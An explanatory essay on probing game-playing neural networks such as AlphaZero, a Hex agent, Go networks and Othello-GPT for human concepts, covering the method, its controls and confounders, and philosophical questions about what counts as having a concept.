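# Human concepts and the machine's own: what probing shows about chess and Go programs

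## What it means to say a game program has a concept

Several chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and some reached that level without training on human games. Researchers who want to know what such a program has learned often look inside it for ideas that human players use, such as king safety or mobility. They usually train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the idea from the program's internal activity. When the prediction succeeds, they often conclude that the program represents the idea. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on facts about neural networks and partly on what it takes to have a concept.

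Philosophers argued about the minds of chess programs long before anyone probed one. Daniel Dennett told a well-known story in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (1977), reprinted in his book *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Although the rival program had explicit representations, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the story against Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking works on sentence-like symbols inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists Dennett among the philosophers who deny that there are inner objects of the kind Fodor's theory needs.

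*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) points out that quite different mechanisms could produce the play that the designer's remark describes. A program might consider its less valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, the program will turn to the queen too soon. Or a program might fight for the centre with poor tactics, so that good opponents regularly force it to bring the queen out to protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarked, bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal. Or the code might contain a plain instruction to move the queen early, which the program executes without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The designer's remark predicts the play about equally well in each case, so its success as a prediction cannot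 show which mechanism the program uses.

### How AlphaZero works

Much of the probing work focuses on AlphaZero, a game agent (a program that has learned to choose moves in a game) built by DeepMind. It combines a neural network with a search procedure, and it is harder to understand than a hand-written program, whose code a programmer can at least read.

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids of numbers. Twelve grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and others record such things as castling rights and whose turn it is. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that also takes in the seven preceding positions, which makes 119 grids in all. These numbers pass through twenty layers. Each layer computes a correction to its input and adds it to that input. The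 output is a list of 16,384 numbers, called the layer's activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves to which the policy gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has not yet tried often. It then chooses its move by how often the search went through each candidate. Because the network steers the search towards promising lines, AlphaZero needs to follow only a few. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning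 Algorithm*, reported that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a champion conventional engine. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest.

Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes), so the first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides, choosing every move by search, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

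(r − v)² − π · log p

together with a penalty on large weights. Here r is the actual result of the game, v the network's value, p its policy and π the move probabilities that came out of the search. The first term pulls the value towards what really happened. The second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, which are usually a little better than the network's own, so play improves round after round.

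Stockfish 8 contains a function that scores king safety, and anyone can find it because a programmer wrote and named it. AlphaZero has only weights and activations, so the people studying it have to supply any names for what these do. It was given no human chess knowledge apart from the rules, which made it attractive to McGrath and colleagues. A network that learns from human data may mirror human categories only because people put those categories into the data.

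### What a probe measures

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), for a method of studying what a network's intermediate layers contribute. Others were already using much the same method to look for grammar in language-processing networks. Belinkov reviewed that literature critically in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

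In the chess work, a human-chosen concept is any function c that assigns a number to each position. McGrath and colleagues give the bishop pair as a simple example: c is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if it does not. For a layer with activations z, the probe is

g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust w and b until g(z) comes as close as possible to c on a set of training positions. They leave the network itself untouched, and then score the probe on positions that they kept aside. McGrath and colleagues took their positions from a database of human games, with up to 100,000 for training each probe. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the positive and negative cases. They also penalised large weights, which pushes most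 of the weights to zero and makes the probe rely on a small share of the activations.

The position on the board already determines whether a player has the bishop pair, so a high probe score does not mean the network has added information about it. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted image, which contains just as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. The layers of a network can make a property easier to read off, and a linear probe measures how easy it has become to do so with a very limited method. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the property itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's capacity more than the network's. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run the same probe on the raw input for comparison.

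### Decoding, use and identity

McGrath and colleagues used probes to recover many human concepts from AlphaZero, some of them surprisingly complex. If a probe for king safety scores well on some layer, the statement that the network represents king safety could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that a simple probe can decode king safety from the program's activations. A good score on held-out positions establishes this more or less directly.

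A stronger claim is that the network uses what the probe recovers, so that its policy or value would come out differently if that part of the activations were different. The probe's score does much less to support this claim. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the network, and that nothing in the probe's training refers back to the task for which the network learned its activations. It is easy to think of properties that a probe can decode but the network probably doesn't use. For example, if a network tracks where the queen stands, a probe can decode whether the queen is on a light square by putting its weight on the light squares, though the network may have no use for that fact. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this limit in the final version of their study, writing that concept methods of this type capture correlation and not causation.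 The caution still applies. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the early probing studies with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and add that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

The strongest claim is that the network has the concept of king safety itself, rather than a related quantity such as the number of enemy pieces close to the king or the chance of being mated within the next few moves. These quantities rise and fall together in most games, so a probe trained to predict one will do fairly well by picking up another. The same problem arises with language models. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with high accuracy, when the activations may only encode which word it is. McGrath and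 colleagues acknowledge the problem in chess. Their tests on held-out positions show that whatever the probe has found carries over to new games, but a related quantity could carry over just as well.

Evidence that a network uses the activations a probe reads does not show that those activations represent the human concept. The network might defend more carefully whenever they are high, but be responding to nearby enemy pieces rather than to the concept. A failed probe also does not show that a concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that no linear probe can read.

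### Concepts that cover the same positions

Part of the difficulty in saying that two concepts are identical is logical. The extension of a concept is the set of things it is true of, which for a chess concept is a set of positions. Two different concepts can be coextensive, meaning that they have the same extension. In a stock philosophical example, every creature with a heart also has kidneys and vice versa, but thinking of an animal as having a heart is not the same as thinking of it as having kidneys.

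A probe could look for the bishop pair on the raw board by counting the player's bishops and checking for two, but strictly this tests only for having two bishops. A player who promotes a pawn to a bishop can end up with two bishops on the same colour of square, which are not a bishop pair. Hardly anyone does this, so the two concepts agree on practically every position in a database of human games. A researcher who worries about the difference can compose positions where the two differ and test them.

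Some descriptions can't be separated by any position, however odd. Leaving aside resignations and lapsed clocks, the rules of chess make "the side to move is checkmated" and "the side to move has lost, and the rules allow no further move" true of exactly the same positions. The first describes an attack on a king that has no escape, and the second describes the result of the game, so a learner might grasp the result without understanding the attack. But the correct labels are identical, so no probe can do better on one than on the other. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function from positions to numbers, which means there is only one concept here. That definition is sensible for running experiments, but it leaves out the question of whether different concepts can sort positions identically. Anyone who thinks there are two concepts has to locate the difference elsewhere, perhaps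 in how the system arrives at its verdict or in what the verdict leads it to do. The same problem arises for concepts that come in degrees, such as king safety, where each position gets a score instead of a yes or no.

### Thin and demanding readings

How much this matters depends on what a system must do to have a concept. On a thin reading, it only has to sort cases in a certain way and act on the sorting. If some pattern in AlphaZero's activations is strong when the king is exposed and weak when it is not, and the policy shifts towards defensive moves when the pattern is strong, then on this reading the network has roughly the concept of an exposed king.

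More demanding readings require that the agent can combine the concept freely with others. Fodor's argument for a language of thought relies on a capacity of this kind, which he called systematicity. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* illustrates it with the example that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A player with the full concept of a safe king can apply it to either side, deny it, and use it in a supposition, as in "if my king were safe, I could take that pawn". Demanding readings may also require that the agent can recognise its errors, for example by discovering that a king it took to be safe was not. Similarly, Cummins speaks of belief only when a representation is available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment by evidence.

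AlphaZero does not do well by these standards, though it has something that resembles error correction. Its tree search can override the network's first estimate of a position by looking further ahead, and training moves the value towards the results of actual games. Both correct the evaluation, but neither includes a step at which the program identifies "the king is safe" as the thing it got wrong. Cummins's distinction between executing a rule and representing one also limits what a probe could show here. Any chess principles AlphaZero has are in its weights, which it executes like the instruction to move the queen early. A probe reads only the activations, which are closer to representations because the network computes them anew for each position. So a probe might show that the network registers a particular king as unsafe, but it could not show that the network believes kings ought to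 be kept safe.

The debate about probes needs only the thin reading, plus the requirement that the agent can get things wrong. On the demanding readings, AlphaZero would probably fail for reasons unrelated to probes, and the interesting question would never come up. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, attributes to Fodor a "robust" notion of representation that leaves room for misrepresentation. For example, the pattern that seems to track exposed kings might be strong in a position where every grandmaster would call the king safe. The network has made a mistake if the pattern stands for an exposed king, but it may be right if the pattern stands for enemy pieces near the king. An agent can be mistaken in this sense without being able to notice it, so this requirement is much weaker than requiring the agent to recognise its errors. But it does presuppose that there is a fact about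 what the pattern stands for.

When a probe for a human concept succeeds and the network uses what the probe found, the central question is whether any fact determines that the network has that concept rather than a closely related one. One answer is that no fact does. Several descriptions fit everything the network computes and every move it chooses, and nothing further determines which is correct. Philosophers call this position content indeterminacy. The rival answer draws on success semantics, a theory that explains what a belief is about by the conditions under which acting on it succeeds. On this view, the distinctions that help the agent win determine which concepts it has, and chess players may have no words for those concepts.

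## Human chess concepts found in AlphaZero by probing

McGrath and colleagues treat any function from positions to numbers as a concept, so anything a programmer can calculate from the board counts, whether or not a player would recognise it as an idea. A practical advantage of this definition is that the correct answers do not depend on the network. They stay the same for every layer and every stage of training, so if a probe's score changes, the network's activations must have changed.

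The definition also assumes that a concept has a single correct value in every position, even a concept like king safety, on which strong players can disagree. And since researchers have to write each function in advance, they can only find ideas they already had. Belinkov warns that choosing the properties beforehand can bias the conclusions of probing studies in general.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function combines separate scores for features such as material, mobility, threats, space and king safety. Most come in several versions, for White, Black or the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. The researchers chose this old version of Stockfish because Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already described at length how AlphaZero differs from it in their book *Game Changer* (2019). They programmed another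 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces or how many passed pawns a side has. A few depend on more than the position. For example, one group records whether the next move in the game was a capture on a particular square, which depends on what the player chose.

The name of a concept can suggest more than its function contains. Stockfish's king safety score depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well the pawns shelter it, and a few penalties. A probe for king safety might pick up other quantities by accident, such as a count of enemy pieces near the king, but something very like that count is already part of Stockfish's score. So a successful probe shows at most that this formula can be recovered.

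### How the study worked

The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They used human games because AlphaZero's own play changes during training, and scores from different stages would not have been comparable if the positions had changed too.

For a concept that comes in degrees, such as mobility, the probe leaves out the squeezing step σ and is simply g(z) = w · z + b. With 16,384 weights and only 100,000 training positions, it could easily fit accidents of the data. McGrath and colleagues therefore used sparse linear regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

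(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(|w| + |b|)

Here N is the number of training positions, zₙ the activations for position n, cₙ the concept's value in that position, and |w| the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first part is the average squared error. The second penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose λ for each probe by testing two or three values on a separate set of positions.

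They then scored each probe on 30,000 further positions. For concepts that come in degrees they used

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always answers with the average scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. At an r² of 0.75, the squared errors add up to a quarter of what they would be if the probe always gave the average. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. Half of the positions are positive cases, so guessing again scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

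The researchers repeated this for each concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during its million training steps. They charted the resulting grid of scores for each concept in a what-when-where plot, named for showing what concept a probe can recover, when in training, and where in the network.

Two edges of each chart serve as controls. At layer zero, the probe uses the raw input. At training step zero, it uses the activations of a network with random weights. The second control matters because even an untrained network turns the input into a much longer list of numbers, which might make some concepts easier to predict. The researchers also gave every position a random number and trained probes to predict those numbers. In the final version of the study, they report that these probes scored zero everywhere.

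### What the probes recovered

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, surprisingly well. After ten layers, r² was above 0.75 in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. It was very low early in training, began to climb substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000.

Many other concepts showed a similar pattern. Probes recovered little from the raw input or the untrained network, and often little from any layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose steeply over the early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later layers either select moves or compute things that were not on their list. The bishop pair does not fit this pattern. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers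 in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, notes that it shows up most clearly in AlphaZero's middle to late layers, and only very late in training.

Some of the concepts involve looking ahead, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probes for this concept kept improving all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, rather than leaving all such work to tree search. Training would favour this, since it pulls the policy towards the moves that the search chooses. The gradual improvement also makes sense given the network's structure. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to work out where a bishop can go on a long diagonal. Probes can therefore detect captures by nearby pieces in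 earlier layers than captures from across the board.

By contrast, in well-trained networks the scores for threats, material and imbalance were easiest to recover from an early layer and much harder to recover after it. (Imbalance compares the mix of pieces on the two sides, and awards a bonus for the bishop pair, for example.) McGrath and colleagues give two possible reasons. The later layers may discard the information after it has been used, or they may keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A third possibility is that AlphaZero's assessments move away from Stockfish's as it gets stronger. Some evidence for this comes from the material score, which Stockfish adjusts for the position. The researchers also tried a plain count, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The difference between the two sides on this count became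 easier to recover in deeper layers. So the later layers probably still represent which side has more material, though Stockfish's way of assessing it may fade.

The difference in material is a simple sum over the pieces on the board, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it from the raw input. The sparse probes could not, apparently because the penalty kept them from using enough of the board. The penalty may also explain some of the other failures. Most of the concepts that the probes recovered poorly concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. A few scored close to zero at every layer and every stage. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need many weights to cover them, which the penalty discourages. The failures are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks these concepts.

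In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar fade in a transformer (the type of network used for language models) that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had labelled for six strategic ideas, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Their probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but mostly only 50–65% of the time by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the later layers drift towards "alien representations". Falling scores alone don't establish this, since the network may encode the same ideas in a less accessible way. A more flexible probe also lost accuracy with depth, but it did worse than the simple ones overall, possibly because it had few labelled positions to learn from.

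McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second AlphaZero network, trained from different random starting weights, and the charts were very similar. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They did not release the weights or activations, so outsiders cannot check the results on the same networks. Separate runs sometimes produced different play, however. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black usually replies on move three with either the pawn move a6 or a knight move that starts the Berlin Defence. Of four trained networks, two gave a6 a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave the Berlin about 90%.

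The researchers also worked in the other direction, training a simple model to predict AlphaZero's value from human concepts. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. When they used six of Stockfish's terms, material was an important predictor early on, while king safety, threats and mobility did not gain much weight until about 32,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, described a similar order after comparing games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen these results. He first noticed a better grasp of material, and then of king safety. The agreement is encouraging, but a model that predicts the value from human concepts need not compute it the way the network does. Kramnik's description, like the designer's remark in Dennett's story,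 is about how the program plays, and several mechanisms could produce the same play.

### Where the probe and Stockfish disagree

Even the best probes made errors. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, from the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer ten of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

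The paper suggests that the explanation lies in how the two programs search. Stockfish's evaluation function scores a position as it stands. If Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to take Black's queen in return, the function counts Black as a queen ahead, even though the advantage will last only one move. This does no harm in Stockfish's games, because its search follows exchanges further before relying on the score. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's estimate of the position. A network whose activations reflect the coming capture will do better in such cases.

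The researchers call this case a "difference of opinion" between the two programs. They found the pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff, so it did not result from a search for such patterns. Still, it rests on a dozen positions, and they expect that many errors elsewhere only reflect a probe that fits badly.

In these positions the probe was arguably closer to the truth about who stood better, yet the scoring method counted its answers as its worst mistakes, because r² measures agreement with Stockfish's evaluation function rather than accuracy about chess. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of ground truth is arbitrary. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have given different labels, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish does. A low score is therefore ambiguous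 for any concept that involves judgement. If a probe for threats does badly, AlphaZero may not represent threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because probes for specific threats, such as the chance to capture a queen, did well.

The outliers also raise a doubt about the successes. The researchers trained the probe to predict Stockfish's score, but it seems to have picked up something in AlphaZero that Stockfish's function leaves out. Perhaps nothing in the network corresponds to Stockfish's score, and the probe does well because AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning matches that score in most positions. An r² above 0.75 would then show that two strong programs' evaluations usually agree, which is much less surprising than finding Stockfish's concept inside AlphaZero.

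### What a rising score measures

A rising score cannot mean that the network is adding information about a concept, because each layer works only from the activations of the layer before. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. If X is the concept's value, Z₁ the activations of one layer and Z₂ those of a later layer, then

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer can lose information, for instance by giving two different positions the same activations, but no later layer can get it back.

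Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved the corresponding result for language networks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A network's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They also argued that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can find, and that there is no real difference between a probe that reads a property off the activations and one that learns to compute it. With AlphaZero, such a probe could score almost perfectly on any layer that preserves the position, even in an untrained network. The chess work is therefore concerned with how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

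McGrath and colleagues adopt such a definition, predictive V-information, in the final version of their study. It measures how much an observer limited to certain methods can learn about something. For an observer limited to linear functions, it is proportional to the r² of the best such function, so a what-when-where plot can be read as showing how accessible a concept becomes to a linear observer. But the network may contain nothing that works like this observer. A probe can add up activations from all 64 squares at once, while each layer combines activations only from nearby squares, so the next layer may be unable to use information that the probe reads easily. The next layer may also be able to use information that the probe reads poorly, because layers can compute nonlinear functions.

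A probe also does some work of its own, even if it is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much. They studied probes that label the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison they created a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

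selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's success on the real task is weak evidence about the activations, because it could have learned almost any labelling. These results support the choice of linear probes for AlphaZero, but they also show that linear probes can memorise a good deal.

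Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, a language network, than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that each word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. Something similar could affect what-when-where plots, which compare layers by score alone. For example, threats may be easier to predict from early layers partly because piece locations are easier to read there.

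The random numbers in the AlphaZero study are a useful check against mistakes such as test positions leaking into the training set, but they do not show how much of a concept a probe could construct by itself. McGrath and colleagues removed all duplicate positions and gave each remaining one its own random number, so nothing a probe learned in training could help it with a new position. Even an extremely powerful probe should score zero. Hewitt and Liang's control task is different because each word keeps its random label across sentences, so a probe that has memorised the label can apply it in a new sentence.

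A proper control task for chess is not obvious. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A chess position is more like a sentence, since most positions rarely recur. One option would be to assign a fixed random value to every combination of piece and square, and to train probes to predict the total for each position. That total has no meaning in chess, so a probe's score would show how much it can compute from the locations of the pieces alone.

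Some researchers doubt that control tasks isolate the probe's contribution, even for language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that got about 74% of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe, since the activations may also contain information that helps with the random labels. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

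### Concept or confounder

Even a probe that passes every control may have detected a confounder, a quantity related to the concept being tested. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that with a probe "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself".

Their own data contain an example of how easily a confounder can arise. One activation in the first layer detects pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. Across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, it also tends to be higher when rooks are on a1 and a8. It cannot be detecting those rooks, because a first-layer activation depends only on a three-by-three block of squares, and the corners are too far away. The central arrangement occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. A probe for "there is a rook on a1" could therefore become more accurate by putting weight on this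 activation, even though the activation carries no direct information about the rook.

A sparse probe might also find only part of a concept. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks the square of any queen that can be captured. Because training penalizes the probe for each weight it uses, the probe may use only the squares where queens are most often in danger. It could then score fairly well while missing the same threat elsewhere on the board.

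Testing probes on unusual positions can expose some confounders. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled places. The accuracy of their best type of probe fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and it does play Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the drop in accuracy may be partly due to the probes, which could have learned features that accompany an outpost only in ordinary games. McGrath and colleagues took their test positions from the same archive as their training positions, so their scores would not reveal a confounder of this kind.

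They also say that no particular value of r² establishes that a concept is present, though they find a sharp jump to a high score more convincing. To separate a concept from a confounder, researchers would normally change one and hold the other fixed. The rules of chess often prevent this, as when moving a pinned queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Researchers can change the activations directly instead, but that may put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

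## Whether the network uses the concept a probe finds

A network uses a concept a probe has found if changing the relevant activations changes its play in the way the concept predicts. Among other concepts, probes recovered the threat of immediate checkmate from AlphaZero. Suppose a researcher could alter the activations so that the probe no longer detected this threat, while leaving everything else the network computes about the position unchanged. If the network uses the concept, its policy should now give less probability to moves that prevent the mate. If the policy just becomes erratic, the activations affect play, but their role may have little to do with mating threats.

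### Harding's criteria for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding writes mainly about language networks but intends the criteria to apply to neural networks more widely. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. She also describes a test for each criterion, and the mating threat illustrates how these tests would work in chess.

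The information criterion asks only for a probe that succeeds on positions it has not seen, and AlphaZero's network meets it.

Testing for use requires an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the activations. If h stands for the original activations, a(h) for the altered ones and g for the probe, the intervention must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probe gives "threat" and "no threat" equal probability. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding requires this for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. In practice, researchers would have to settle for a sample. Probes for other properties, such as the location of the queens, must meanwhile give nearly the same predictions as before. Without this control condition, the intervention might scramble the information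 about the queens, and the network would play worse for that reason. If the intervention meets both conditions and the output gets worse "in an expected way", the network uses the information. Here, it should overlook mating threats more often but play no worse in positions that contain none.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher intervenes in the opposite direction. The researcher finds a position where the opponent threatens mate, the probe detects no threat, and the network selects a move that ignores it. The researcher then alters the activations until the probe detects the threat, again without disturbing other properties. If the network now selects a defensive move, its error came from misrepresenting the position. If it still doesn't defend, the error has another cause. The network may represent the threat but overestimate its own attack.

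*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a list of criteria for diagnosing representation need not include this last criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. But the test is useful for checking a label. The rules of chess determine whether there is a mating threat, whereas the "correct" value for king safety comes from Stockfish. If shifting the activations towards Stockfish's value regularly made the network play worse, there would be reason to doubt that the activations represent king safety as Stockfish defines it.

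### Comparing what a network encodes with how it plays

Researchers can also look for a link between concepts and play without changing the activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) does this for Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. The paper examines an agent trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board, using nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest, the bridge, is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

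For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 artificial boards and trained linear probes to tell which ones contained it. Controls are hard to design for chess, so they moved the contents of every cell to a different cell, in the same way on every board, and trained further probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well on real and scrambled boards, since scrambling only changes the order of its inputs. Any advantage on the real boards must therefore come from the network's layers.

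They then built 100 boards per pattern to test the agent's behaviour. In the test for the bridge, the opponent plays in one cell of the bridge, and the agent loses unless it replies in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces, and probes for most of them did much better than the controls. Results were weaker for patterns that show where not to move. For example, a dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, but the fully trained agent still moved into dead cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it doesn't change who wins.

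The concepts the agent encoded therefore matched its play fairly well, but during training its results on the behavioural tests started to improve before the probes' results did. Lovering and colleagues think that tree search finds the right replies first, and that the network learns them later as it is trained to match the search's choices. If so, the agent passes tests early in training because of search, and the network may not yet have the concept.

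Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish a causal link. They did not check, for instance, whether the agent misplays the same boards on which it fails to recognise a pattern. Behaviour, like a probe's score, can also fit more than one concept. They point out that an agent could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by using a single, more general idea, which is to interrupt a chain with which the opponent is about to win. The scores differed somewhat from pattern to pattern, which suggests that the individual patterns matter too.

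The Hex researchers could generate their labels because each pattern has a precise shape, but many Go concepts, such as "sente" (roughly, having the initiative), have no agreed precise definition. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from human commentators instead. They collected about 10,000 games with more than 458,000 comments, which volunteers had written for weaker players. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They did this for a network trained to imitate human players and for ELF OpenGo, which was trained by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero.

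Each probe's score is how often it ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment does not, so guessing scores 0.5. "Pincer", a way of attacking a stone near the corner, scored 0.91 for both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored only 0.69 for the imitator and 0.73 for ELF OpenGo. Overall, Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary words used as controls.

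A label of this kind records that a commentator mentioned an atari, whether or not there was one on the board. Commentators often leave out obvious things and mention things that did not happen in the game. This noise helps explain why the Go terms averaged only about 0.7, while patterns that the researchers detected with programmed rules, such as walls and ladders, averaged more than 0.95. A probe can also predict a label from something other than the concept itself. "Fuseki" means the opening, so a probe could predict it fairly well just from how few stones are on the board. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko" or "atari", probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use what the probes found. A good score shows that a network's activations help predict what a teacher would mention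 to a student, but a network could play well without drawing those distinctions.

### A wrong label in Othello

The clearest case of a mistaken human label comes from Othello, where researchers had the right facts about the board but described them in the wrong terms. Players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, and it got no reward for winning.

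Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%. The network could not have memorised those games, so they looked for a representation of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error on an untrained network. When the probe was a small neural network, the error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

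In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg kept the linear probe but changed the labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

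Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m · t

A linear probe can add multiples of m and t, but it cannot multiply m by t. Black and White are to move about equally often, so neither quantity alone is much help in predicting a disc's colour. A small neural network can compute the product. The successful probe in the earlier study was probably doing this, converting the network's terms into the researchers' terms.

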